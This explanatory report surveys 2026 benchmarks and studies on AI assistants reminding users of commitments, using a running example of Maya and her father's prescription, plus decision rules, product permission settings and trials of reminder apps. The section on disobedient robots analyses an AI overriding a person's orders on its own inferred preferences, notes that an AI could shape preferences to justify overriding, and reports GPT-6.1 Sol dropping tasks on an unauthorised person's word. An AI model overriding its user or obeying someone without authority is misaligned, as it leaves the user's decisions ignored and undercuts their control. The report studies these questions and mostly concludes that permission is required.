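Even if Maya tells her assistant about the prescription at breakfast, it may fail to remind her at 17:20, or remind her when the tablets are already in her bag. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure both misses and false alarms, and the rates depend heavily on what the model has to do. On one benchmark, the best model missed only 2% of the clearest cases but spoke up in more than half of the cases where it should have stayed silent. Models miss far more commitments when they have to look for the cue, find the right memory or choose the time themselves.

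### A remark that matters later

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models connect something a user said earlier with something the user is about to do. In one task, the user mentions they will share their screen in a video call with a client. Forty-five minutes later, after exchanges about other things, they say their part of the presentation is over and they are opening their bank's website to check on the rent. The assistant should tell them to stop sharing their screen first, although they never asked for a reminder.

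The benchmark has 1,265 tasks based on 488 scenarios. Some scenarios involve an object or setting left in a risky state, like the shared screen. Others involve deadlines, personal rules such as a spending limit, interrupted work, or temporary shortcuts in code. Each scenario has a plain version and one whose last message also contains a request, such as how long a rent payment takes to show up. In the remaining 289 tasks, the model should stay silent because the user has already dealt with the problem or isn't breaking the rule. The table shows how often each model responded correctly.

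| Model | Plain cases | Cases with a competing request | Cases where silence was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 93% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort | 98% | 92% | 44% |

The models that missed least tended to raise the most false alarms. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.2 notice a risk while handling another request, but it barely changed how often the model stayed silent when it should have. The overall scores don't show this weakness clearly because fewer than a quarter of the tasks call for silence. GPT-5.2 at high effort was right on 83% of all the tasks, but a model that gave the relevant reminder every time would have been right on 77%.

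The instructions may have encouraged some of the false alarms. Except in the coding tasks, Zhang and colleagues told every model that a warning was better than letting the user forget. They also tested stronger instructions on a sample of 260 tasks, telling GPT-4o to speak more and GPT-5.2 to speak less.

| Model and instruction | Plain cases | Cases with a competing request | Cases where silence was right |
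|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 60% | 19% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, told to remind at the slightest hint | 88% | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 at high effort, standard | 99% | 92% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 at high effort, told to speak only if necessary | 95% | 57% | 55% |

Both models reduced one type of error, missed commitments or false alarms, by making more of the other. Even after a warning that false alarms would count heavily against it, GPT-5.2 still raised one in 45% of the cases where it should have stayed silent. The wording of the instructions therefore can't fully explain its false alarms.

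False alarms would matter even more in daily life, where most moments don't call for a reminder. Suppose that 50 moments in Maya's day resemble these tasks and a commitment is due at only five of them. At the rates for plain cases, GPT-5.2 at high effort would raise all five on most days, but it would also give about 25 false alarms, so only one reminder in six would be right. GPT-4o would raise about three of the five and give about eight false alarms. These totals are probably too pessimistic, because the silent cases in TriggerBench closely resemble the ones that need a reminder, and many real moments would be easier to dismiss.

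Models may miss commitments more often in real conversations than they did in this benchmark. Before testing, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 only the early remark and the final message from each scenario. They repaired the scenarios it couldn't solve and discarded those it still got wrong. This kept unsolvable tasks out of the benchmark, but probably also removed some of the vague remarks that people make in real conversations.

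### Why a model can know something and not mention it

A model that fails to give a reminder may still have the information. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ended the same dialogues with a direct question, such as where the user had put a laptop charger. They also lengthened the dialogues with unrelated conversation, up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

On direct questions, which test retrospective memory, GPT-4o was right at least 98% of the time at every dialogue length. It did worse on prospective memory, where it had to bring up the same facts without being asked. Its success rate there was over 90% when it saw only the early remark and the final message, but under 40% in the longest dialogues. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B fell from 96% to 44%.

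Tasks about personal rules were the exception, and GPT-4o still handled about 90% of them at 100,000 tokens. This is probably because the last message tends to repeat words from the rule. For example, someone who has set a limit on takeaway orders will mention takeaway again when they break it.

Newer models may have a smaller gap. In dialogues of about 40,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 at high effort got 93% of the plain cases right, compared with 51% for GPT-4.1. But it got 78% right when it also had a request to answer, and it stayed silent in only 40% of the cases where it should have.

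Asking for a reminder helped a lot. The researchers rewrote the early remarks so that the user asked to be warned if they seemed to have forgotten, without saying when the warning would be needed. In the scenarios about objects and settings, GPT-4.1's success rate on plain cases rose from 57% to 100%, and in the longer dialogues from 32% to 81%. False alarms in these scenarios also increased, from 18% to 27% in the shorter dialogues. Maya would therefore do better to say "remind me to collect Dad's prescription" than to only mention her promise.

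Permanently keeping a short list of important facts in the model's context can also help. In one dialogue, the user mentions that they and their partner drink an anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 p.m. Later, while sorting camera files, the user asks what time it is. Three memory systems searched for related passages and found only ones about photography, so the model answered "4:35" without mentioning the toast. A simplified version of Letta, a memory system that keeps such a list, had included the toast in it.

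With this list, GPT-4.1 handled 54% of the cases with a competing request, compared with 37% when it had the full dialogue. But its false alarm rate rose from 23% to 45%, so its overall accuracy barely improved, from 60% to 62%. The list kept the commitments available to the model but didn't make it much better at identifying which ones were still open.

### Forgetting under load

Busy people often forget what they intended to do later, and language models have a similar weakness. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models writing tasks with formatting instructions, such as using only capital letters or ending with a set phrase. Mittal then added other work to the same message, such as trivia questions, arithmetic or an article to summarise, and used code to check whether the models still followed the formatting instructions.

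| Model | Followed the instruction without extra work | With five arithmetic problems | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86% | 67% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 72% | 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 70% | 19 |

Lighter tasks usually reduced compliance less, in one case by only a point. Compliance also depended on the kind of instruction. Models rarely broke instructions to avoid certain words, which apply throughout the answer. An instruction to end with a set phrase is more like a delayed intention, and DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate on such instructions fell by 50 points when the model also had to solve an arithmetic problem. Each kind had only six instructions, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

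Adding a heading that marked the instruction as important and a reminder at the end of the message raised compliance to 90–100%. But this version also omitted the original writing task, so part of the improvement may have come from the models having less to do. The reminder was unreliable with several instructions. It raised o4-mini's success rate by 25 points in one combination of instructions and arithmetic and lowered it by 20 in another, although each result came from very few messages. With five instructions and three arithmetic problems, o4-mini followed all five instructions only about a third of the time.

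Mittal's instructions specified exactly what the model should do and stayed in its context throughout, so a poor search or a missing record can't explain the failures. The failures also differ from missed promises, because the model had to remember something about its own answer rather than about the user's life.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with harder tasks. They had the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solve a competition mathematics problem after the user's early remark and before the reminder was due. The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after the shortest solutions (about 3,000 tokens) and 40% of the time after the longest (about 50,000 tokens).

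Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave the reminder in 47% of cases after a correct answer and 38% after a wrong one. One proposed explanation is that struggling with a problem uses up more of a model's capacity than solving it. With 415 cases in total, though, the gap could still be due to chance.

### Cues that an agent has to look for

In TriggerBench, the user's last message always contains the cue, but many real cues appear elsewhere. Maya's pharmacy might email her that the prescription is ready, and her assistant would need to check her inbox to find out. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) includes such cues in its simulated week, which also tested the memory systems in the previous section. Liu and Gabriel based the week on Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory in people.

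The week has 80 steps and 81 scored tasks. At each step the agent reads a short scene, chooses an ordinary activity, and selects any delayed tasks that are due. In one step the agent is making breakfast and can pour coffee, open a note or check the window. Its list of possible tasks includes taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing a form, picking up a library book and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due, while some of the other tasks will be due later and some are decoys that are never due.

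The agent can't see the time unless it checks the clock. Fifteen tasks depend on other hidden sources, such as email, a calendar, a bank balance or a parcel tracker. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, two Mistral models and three sizes of Qwen3, with several kinds of help. The table gives averages and totals for all eight. F1, the score used earlier, penalises both misses and false alarms.

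| Help for the agent | Average F1 | False alarms | Clock tasks done on time | Other hidden-source tasks done on time | Checks of hidden sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 | 46% | 3% | 106 |
| A to-do list that it updates at each step | 62.8% | 134 | 45% | 2% | 118 |
| Regular prompts to check, if it turns them on | 65.1% | 178 | 55% | 10% | 130 |
| Prompts to check every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 60% | 16% | 203 |
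| Three helper agents and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 60% | 5% | 1,661 |

The paper's tables show that 65.1% is the average score of all eight models with help, although the abstract reports it as the best result and attributes it to an agent using GPT-5.4. With the same help, GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%, the highest score in the study. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% without help.

The average also depends a lot on one small model. Optional prompts raised Qwen3-8B's score from 42% to 72%, well above the 49% that the much larger Qwen3-32B reached with the same kind of help. Without Qwen3-8B, the to-do list would average slightly higher than the optional prompts, at 65.0% to 64.1%. Every model went through the same simulated week, so the small differences between kinds of help may not hold in a different week.

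The poor results with hidden sources are much clearer. Without help, the eight models made 106 checks in 640 steps and completed only 3% of the tasks that depended on a source other than the clock. In one case, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never checked for news of a library book. Prompts every half hour raised the completion rate to 16% but also more than doubled the false alarms.

More checking wasn't enough either. The helper agents increased the number of checks to about 16 times the number without help, but completed only 5% of these tasks. They also did worse on tasks whose cue was in plain sight, completing 45% of them. Liu and Gabriel conclude that agents need to stop checking at the right point and use what they find to make a decision.

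Tasks that the agent heard about on one day and had to do on another were also hard. With the best kind of help, the models completed half of them on average. They completed at most 47% of the tasks that a later message changed or rescheduled. If Maya's father calls at noon and they move her errand to tomorrow, an assistant may well mishandle the change.

A better record of intentions can reduce both errors at once. Bei and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 raised 46 false alarms in this week without a memory system and six with PRO-MEMORY, which also cut its misses from 46% to 32%. DeepSeek-Chat's score of 82.9 with the Prospective Intention Store, reported earlier, is higher than any in Liu and Gabriel's own tests. Reducing one error therefore doesn't have to increase the other, although it often does when the only change is to the instructions or to add prompts to check.

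### Finding the memory and choosing the moment

The first two benchmarks divide the day into messages or steps, so a model only has to decide whether to speak at a given point. An assistant in a pair of glasses has no such divisions. *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation, MemoProBench, which combines real video from cameras that people wore with an invented written record of a year in the wearer's life.

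In one clip, the wearer goes to use a coffee maker. According to the record, they once started it without a mug under the spout and had to clean up the overflow, and another time they used a dirty mug. The assistant should suggest putting a clean mug in place before they start the machine. The relevant memories make up about 0.2% of a record that averages 618,000 tokens.

In the main setup, the assistant decides every two seconds whether to speak. It succeeds only if it speaks exactly once, within the right stretch of the clip, and says something useful that draws on the right memory. The benchmark has 800 test clips with one right moment to speak in each. For another 150 clips, the researchers removed the relevant memory from the records, so the assistant should say nothing.

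With an ordinary similarity search, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 15% of clips, GPT-5.3-Chat in 10%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 8.5% and Qwen3.8-27B in 7%. Giving the models as much of the record as would fit didn't help. With that much context, GPT-5.3-Chat gave a good reminder at the right moment in 84% of clips, but it spoke 13 times per clip on average and never met the benchmark's standard for success.

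To find out what was going wrong, Zeng and colleagues controlled which memories two models received and when, using 150 clips.

| What the model received | GPT-5.3-Chat | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The right memory, only at the right moment | 96% | 77% |
| The right memory throughout the clip | 38% | 26% |
| Search results, only at the right moment | 15% | 7% |
| Search results throughout the clip | 8% | 5% |

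The 96% success rate shows that GPT-5.3-Chat could write a suitable reminder, but it is little evidence that the model could judge when to speak, because the arrival of the memory was itself a signal to do so. When the right memory was always available, the model had to choose the moment itself, and its success rate fell to 38%. The rate was 15% when the model had to rely on a search for the memory but still received the results only at the right moment. In the realistic case, where it had to both rely on search and choose the moment, it succeeded in 8% of clips.

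Timing is difficult partly because the assistant must repeatedly decide whether to speak. Suppose an assistant wrongly speaks at 3% of the moments when it should be silent. If it decides every two seconds, it makes 30 decisions in a minute of video. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting through a minute when it should be silent without an error is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. An assistant that seems reliable at any one moment can thus interrupt Maya several times on her way to the station.

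This also makes the benchmarks hard to compare. ProMemAgent, described in the previous section, had an F1 of 75 on CPMBench, but there the assistant makes only one decision, at a preset moment.

### What a gate and training added

Zeng and colleagues then built MemoProAgent to improve both the memory and the timing. It has the model name the object the wearer is looking at or using, then searches a network of memories that links objects to past events and to lasting facts, such as the wearer's sensitivity to caffeine. A second call to a language model reads the results and passes on either one fact that may justify an interruption or nothing. The first model then decides whether to speak, taking into account what it has already said.

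This raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 7% to 37.5% and GPT-5.3-Chat's from 10% to 38%, without training. The researchers also tested the Qwen3.8-27B version on a sample of 150 clips, removing one part of the system at a time.

| Version of MemoProAgent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete, without training | 37% |
| No gate | 24% |
| Similarity search instead of the network of memories | 21% |
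| No record of what it has already said | 8% |

The assistant's record of its own remarks mattered most, because without it the assistant tended to repeat itself. Keeping such a record doesn't require a sophisticated model of the person, and an assistant for Maya could easily do it.

The gate greatly reduced false alarms. Qwen3.8-27B with a similarity search spoke in 77% of the clips where it should have said nothing, while MemoProAgent spoke in 15%. But none of those clips had a relevant memory, so they resemble a day when Maya never promised anything, not a day when she had already collected the tablets. The gate is instructed to pass nothing on if a later memory clearly resolves the matter, but these clips don't test whether it follows that instruction.

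Training the model that writes the reminders raised the success rate further, to 42.4%. The training rewarded the model for staying silent when a reminder would be mistimed and for giving a single good reminder at the right moment. This mainly made the assistant repeat itself less, as the share of clips in which it spoke more than once fell from 22% to 14%. The share with at least one good, timely reminder stayed at about 54%, so the trained assistant still missed the right moment or said the wrong thing in nearly half of the clips.

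The success rate also rose on 100 clips from a different collection of kitchen videos, from 41% before training to 49% after. This suggests that the model learned something general about when to speak, not only patterns specific to one set of videos.

### How far the rates apply to real life

All three benchmarks use invented records of people's lives. Language models wrote the year of memories in MemoProBench and most of TriggerBench's scenarios, starting from 82 that researchers wrote by hand. Real records would have more gaps and contradictions, and people would mention many things they never meant to do. But with an invented record, researchers know exactly which memory justifies a reminder, and the controlled comparison above would require that knowledge.

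These benchmarks also record every change in their invented users' lives. In TriggerBench, a user who has solved a problem says so in the dialogue, and PM-Bench includes a message about each cancelled task. None of the false-alarm rates therefore covers someone who has changed their mind without saying so, which was the hardest case for Maya's assistant to detect.

GPT-4o judged the answers in TriggerBench and the content of the reminders in MemoProBench. On 104 TriggerBench answers, its verdicts matched those of two of the researchers 94% and 93% of the time, and the researchers' verdicts matched each other 97% of the time. Errors of this size couldn't produce a false-alarm rate of 56%, but they could account for a difference of a few points between models. A program checked the timing of MemoProBench's reminders against windows that human reviewers had approved. PM-Bench and Mittal's study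 didn't use a model as a judge.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026, so current rates may be considerably better. Those models probably miss fewer commitments, since GPT-5.2 missed far fewer plain cases than GPT-4o. False alarms, which increased between the same two models, are harder to predict. Newer models can also miss a commitment they have remembered. In Wei and colleagues' workplace tests, the newer GPT-6.1 Sol did this when it dropped tasks because of what the wrong person said.

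## When should an assistant remind, stay silent, ask or act?

After Maya turned towards the station and a search of her messages found nothing, her assistant estimated a 0.49 probability that she had forgotten the prescription. Whether it should remind her depends on how much a missed errand matters compared with an unwanted message.

### The threshold for a reminder

Let p be the probability that Maya has forgotten. Compared with staying silent, a needed reminder gains b and a needless one costs c. The expected value of reminding her is

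p × b − (1 − p) × c

The assistant should speak if this is above zero, so if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c. Adding p × c to both sides and dividing by b + c gives the rule:

remind if p > c / (b + c)

The table applies it to two versions of Maya's evening, with illustrative values.

| Situation | b | c | Threshold | Expected value of a reminder at 0.49 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her father needs the tablets tonight | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | +4.39 | Remind |
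| He has plenty left, and Maya is on an important call | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.53 | Stay silent |

Only the ratio of b to c affects the threshold, so the assistant doesn't need to measure either in pounds or minutes. It should still consider whether a reminder would work. If Maya sees only half of her notifications in time, b falls from 10 to 5 and the threshold rises to 0.17. The value of c depends on what else she has received today. One needless message takes only a glance, but after the fifth she may mute the assistant and miss the next reminder she needs.

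The value of b should include Maya's father's interests as well as her own. If she forgets the errand, she might lose little, but he would go a night without his medicine. An assistant that counted only her convenience could follow the second row of the table when it should follow the first.

The rule also depends on an accurate probability. Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.49 probability that Maya has forgotten, but she has forgotten in only 5% of such cases. The assistant should then stay silent even with the lower threshold, but it would speak every time. The false alarms in the previous section suggest that language models often misjudge whether a commitment is still open.

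### Looking, asking and waiting

More evidence is useful only if it could change what the assistant does. Before the assistant searched Maya's messages, the probability that she had forgotten was 0.38. With b at 10 and c at 1, the assistant would have reminded her without searching. But the search had a 23% chance of finding that she had dropped the errand or done it, which would have spared her a needless message, so it was worth 0.23 × 1, or 0.23. With b at 1 and c at 2, the search was worth nothing, because the assistant would have stayed silent whatever it found.

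Asking Maya "Are you still going to the pharmacy?" takes some of her attention and also reminds her of the errand. So if the assistant can only offer a reminder, it has little reason to ask first. Asking is more useful before an action where a mistake would be serious.

Suppose the pharmacy delivers. A delivery would be worth 10 if Maya has forgotten the tablets and −8 if she hasn't, because they are already in her bag, she is about to collect them, or her father no longer wants them. Ordering without asking has an expected value of 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 8 = 0.82. If Maya answers in time, asking first raises this to 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1 = 4.39, because a wrong guess then leads only to a needless question, worth −1.

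Waiting can provide evidence too. If Maya is only going to the cash machine at the station, she will soon turn back, and a reminder would have been needless. Suppose that waiting until 17:30 would reveal every case in which she still has the errand in mind, which has a probability of 0.31. Waiting also carries a risk, q, that the reminder comes too late, perhaps because she has put her phone away or caught an earlier train. It is worth waiting if

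0.31 × c > 0.49 × b × q

If b is 10 and c is 1, q has to be below about 0.06, so even a modest risk of missing her is a reason to speak now.

The risk rises as the deadline approaches. Maya has to leave the station by 17:45 to reach the pharmacy by 18:00, because the walk takes fifteen minutes. If her train leaves at 17:35, the last good moment to remind her is before she boards. Once she can no longer reach the pharmacy, b for this reminder falls to almost nothing, but a different message, such as the address of a pharmacy open until ten, may still be worth sending.

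In the second version of the evening, the assistant would stay silent anyway, so it loses little by waiting to see whether the probability reaches 0.67. Another turn towards the station would raise the probability to about 0.67, where speaking and staying silent are almost equally good. But it could never rise above 0.71 however far Maya walked, because the assistant can't tell from her route whether she has forgotten the errand or has dropped or done it. If a needless reminder did three times as much harm as a needed one did good, the threshold would be 0.75, and the assistant would never speak on the evidence of her route alone.

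### When Maya says to forget it

The threshold applies to commitments that Maya may have forgotten. But sometimes she will remember one and tell the assistant to ignore it. Suppose that at the start of the month she asked the assistant to hold her to her Tuesday swim. On the second Tuesday, at 17:20, she tells it to forget the swim and show her the next train.

The best reason to follow the new instruction is that Maya knows things the assistant doesn't. She may have hurt her shoulder that morning, or realised that she dislikes swimming. Dropping the swim is also her decision alone. An assistant that resisted would trust its own model of her over her word, and might press an injured person to exercise.

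But suppose nothing has changed except that the station is in view. Maya expected evenings like this when she asked the assistant to hold her to the plan, and her request was pointless if it gives way at her first "no". In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. If they had obeyed his later order to release him, he would have died. Similar advance requests are now called "Ulysses contracts". For example, a psychiatric patient may request treatment that they expect to refuse when they are ill.

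Ulysses's request was unusually clear because he named the temptation, predicted what he would say, and told the crew how to respond. It also had an obvious limit, since the crew should have untied him if the ship had caught fire. Maya's request had none of this detail. When she made it, the assistant could have asked what it should do if she later refused, and which reasons it should accept without question. She might have chosen one reminder of her request, or a ten-minute delay before the assistant canceled the swim.

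Without such an agreement, the assistant should probably mention Maya's earlier request once, then show her the trains. The next morning, it can ask whether she still wants it to hold her to the plan. Missing one swim does little harm, but an assistant that misjudges what she wants could pester her every Tuesday. The earlier request deserves more weight when she made it explicitly, foresaw this situation, and would lose something she couldn't easily get back.

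The prescription is different because she owes the errand to her father. She can tell the assistant to stop reminding her, because she decides what it sends her, but only he can release her from the promise. The assistant should stop the reminders, keep the obligation on record and offer to help her tell him. It should also mention that he takes his last tablet tonight if she may not know.

The hardest case would be a medicine that Maya's father can't safely miss. A friend who heard her drop the errand might call him anyway. Some people would want an assistant to do the same, while others would stop telling it about their families if it did. Whatever a developer decides, users should know before they confide in the assistant.

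### Can a disobedient robot serve a person better?

Milli and colleagues' comparison of an obedient robot with one that infers preferences, mentioned earlier, is a simpler form of this conflict. In each round, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which might be price and speed, and only the person knows the weights. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so some of their orders are mistakes. The robot that infers preferences estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that seems best. The researchers call its lead over the obedient robot its autonomy advantage:

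Δ = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the ordered action

If the robot has a correct model and uses its average estimate of the weights, Δ is never negative, because the robot disobeys an order only when it expects a better result. If the person never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer the robot takes to learn what the person wants.

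Suppose that Maya always prefers the direct train but asks for the slow one by mistake on a random fifth of days. An assistant that obeys each order is right 80% of the time. One that follows the majority of her last five orders is right 94% of the time, because her correct orders usually outnumber her mistakes.

Now suppose Maya makes no mistakes. She takes the slow train on a fifth of days because it stops near her father's home, and the assistant has no record of those visits. Her orders look exactly the same as before. The obedient assistant is right every time, while the one that follows the majority mistakes her visits for errors and is right only about 77% of the time.

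Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. A robot that was missing features disobeyed more than it should have. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still outperformed a robot that always obeyed. So it is safer for a designer to include a consideration that turns out not to matter, such as a possible promise to someone else, than to leave out one that does.

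As a precaution, a robot can also check itself for early disobedience, the warning sign described earlier. It obeys its first ten orders, and for each one checks whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If it often wouldn't have, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

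Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes was less serious, and with one common method of estimating the weights, it made no difference to the robot's actions. But that result applies to random mistakes, and temptation isn't random. If Maya gives in to the early train every Tuesday, inferring her preferences from her orders protects her no better than obeying them.

Later research has relaxed other assumptions. Milli and colleagues' model treats the person's preferences as fixed, while Carroll and colleagues (2024) let them change, including through the AI's influence. A robot could then seem justified in overriding an order because it had persuaded the person to like the result. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) supports asking before overriding, since a system can detect some biases only by intervening and seeing how the person responds. Wei and colleagues (2026) add orders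 from someone with no right to give them, such as a colleague who cancels another person's request. The robot should refuse these orders even if it has learned nothing about anyone's preferences. These changes make the model more realistic, but an assistant still cannot be sure that its picture of Maya is complete.

### Permission to act on a promise

In the delivery example, ordering without asking had a positive expected value because the probability that Maya had forgotten, 0.49, was above the threshold of 8 / (10 + 8), or 0.44. But Maya hadn't given the assistant permission to spend her money or to send her father's details to a delivery service. A probability of 0.99 would make the order more likely to be useful, but the assistant would still need her permission.

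A reminder leaves the decision to Maya, while ordering a delivery makes it for her and may be hard to undo. A delivery may also fail to keep her promise, because she told her father that she would collect the tablets herself, and he may care as much about seeing her as about getting them. An assistant that has recorded only "her father has his tablets" as the goal would treat a courier delivery as fully meeting it.

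Maya could approve a single order, or give a standing permission with limits, such as ordering her father's repeat prescriptions if delivery costs less than £5. The assistant needs access to her calendar and messages to learn what she has promised, but that access doesn't give it permission to act on those promises. Maya also can't give permission on her father's behalf to share his medical records if he hasn't agreed to it.

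Even help that Maya has authorised can be wasted if she doesn't know about it. In *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) describe a rescue worker who has to find a medical kit on a large floor. A robot is already taking a fire extinguisher to one of the rooms. It collects the kit on the way, shows the worker what is in its wagon, and leaves the wagon in that room. If the robot had not shown the worker the kit, she might have kept searching the other rooms.

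Their robot chooses a plan that minimises

α × k + (1 − α) × D

Here k is the number of steps the robot takes before the person can start, and D is the person's cost with help minus their lowest cost without it. The weight α sets how much waiting matters. There is a limit on k, because someone who has to wait too long may prefer to do the job alone. D must be negative, meaning that the help saves effort, and the person must be able to recognise the saving. If Maya's assistant ordered a delivery without telling her, she might remember the errand on the train and travel back for tablets that were already on their way. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the robot knows the person's goal and that the person is paying attention, but a phone assistant can't rely on either assumption.

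### Approvals in current products

Current products mostly handle permission through settings and prompts. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for the apps a user connects. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Setting | What ChatGPT can do without asking | What this could mean for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing in the app | It asks before looking for the pharmacy's email |
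| Allow read actions | Read information | It finds the email but asks before replying |
| Allow low-risk actions | Take actions it classes as low-risk | It may ask before ordering a delivery, or refuse to order one |
| Allow all actions | Take any action the app supports | It can order the delivery |

The standard account-wide setting doesn't include the last level, though some apps may offer it. OpenAI says that actions such as sending messages, deleting files, making purchases and sharing health information may need more review. A delivery for Maya's father would involve at least two of these. Before such an action, ChatGPT may show a card that names the app and the proposed action. The user can then decline, allow the action once or, in some cases, allow similar actions in future. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without offering the choice.

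OpenAI's dots work between conversations, so they need limits when the user isn't watching. Their unprompted research is read-only, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) states that users define what a dot can do on its own, and lists custom rules and a separate check before the dot acts. Users can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

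In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot sensibly looks things up on its own but asks before acting. It notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but it starts a refund request only once the user approves. Similarly, a dot could check whether the prescription is ready and whether the pharmacy delivers, then ask Maya before ordering.

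Some approvals last longer than the task that prompted them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases in ChatGPT need the user's approval and that dots can now sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the sign-in, but the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). If Maya let a dot sign in to the pharmacy's website to check one prescription, it could still be signed in after she had forgotten about it.

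According to Anthropic's permissions guide for Claude in the Chrome browser, a user can give standing approval for all actions on a website, but Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Anthropic advises using this setting only for sites that the user completely trusts, because Claude may take actions there that the user didn't intend.

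Frequent permission prompts have the same drawback as frequent reminders. In a one-week sample of command-line sessions, Amazon's coding tool Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*). Users had turned approvals off from the start in 13.4% of sessions. If every refusal was right and every approved request was needless, then by the reminder rule the prompts were worthwhile only if stopping an unwanted action did more than 33 times as much good as a needless prompt did harm. That is plausible for deleting a database but not for running a routine test. Some users may also have approved requests without reading them, in which case the prompts didn't protect them.

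Kiro can now use a second language model to review actions. This model approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers the rest to the user. This could reduce prompts, but a safe action can still be unnecessary. If Maya's father had cancelled the errand at noon, she might still approve a delivery at 17:25 because the card listed the right pharmacy and tablets. The assistant should check whether he still wants the tablets before it asks her to approve the order.

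## What happens to people who rely on such assistants?

An assistant that reminds Maya about the prescription helps her keep one promise, but if it reminds her every week, she may come to rely on it and stop keeping track of her errands herself. Benchmarks can't measure such effects, so the evidence has to come from studies of people. Most of these studies tested reminder apps, calendars and other tools simpler than today's assistants.

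### How often people forget

Researchers often repeat that at least half of everyday memory failures are failures of prospective memory. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues put the share at 50–70% in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (2022), citing two older diary studies. Liu and Gabriel put it at "roughly 50%", citing one of those studies, Crovitz and Daniel's two-page *Measurements of everyday memory* (1984). Both figures are shares of the failures that people remember or notice, so they don't show how often people forget.

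Newer diary studies differ on what share of memory failures are prospective. Niedźwieńska, Sołga and colleagues (2020), in *Everyday memory failures across adulthood*, asked 152 adults to record their memory failures for a week as they happened. Prospective memory failures were the most common and the most serious. But in *Individual differences in frequency and impact of daily memory lapses*, 2,018 people aged 25 to 91 kept a diary for eight days, and retrospective memory failures were more common. They reported lapses of either kind on about 40% of days. Laughland and Kvavilashvili, in *How long should a diary be kept?*, extended the period to 28 days and found that people recorded surprisingly few errors. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers sorted the lapses, since Niedźwieńska and colleagues counted absent-minded slips separately.

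Diaries also leave out lapses that the person never notices. If Maya's father managed without his tablets and said nothing, she would not know she had a lapse to record. The larger study examined how lapses affected the person who forgot, but Maya's lapse would mainly harm her father.

Liu and Gabriel cite two 2006 papers on the effects of forgetting. One, by Dismukes, links forgotten cockpit actions to "a substantial share of major airline accidents". The other, by Nelson and colleagues, associates forgetting to take blood pressure medicine with worse cardiovascular health. Liu and Gabriel give no figures for either, and an association doesn't show that forgetting caused the harm. An accident can have several causes, and people who forget their medicine may be less healthy for other reasons.

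*Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer figure for medicines. The participants in this trial, held in Spain and Sweden, had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that usually leaves people able to manage daily life. Nurses counted their remaining pills. Among those who received only their usual care, 39% had taken roughly the right amount of both their main medicines in the month before the final visit. The other 61% include people who skipped doses on purpose or took too many, so that figure isn't a rate of forgetting either.

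### Trials of reminder technology

The same trial tested whether reminders helped. Ghani and colleagues randomly assigned 1,078 pairs, each a person with mild cognitive impairment and a relative or friend who cared for them. Half received 90 minutes of training and a tablet app with reminders for medicines and appointments. After 18 months, 47% of the app group had taken the right amount of both medicines, compared with 39% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and the data are consistent with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of 20 percentage points.

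The app group also rated slightly higher on quality of life, by 0.75 points on a scale from 13 to 52. But in the analysis the researchers had originally planned, the difference was 0.32 points and could easily have been chance. The app didn't measurably reduce the burden on carers. About 40% of the pairs dropped out, and half of the users with recorded data opened the app at most 125 times in the first year, or about once every three days.

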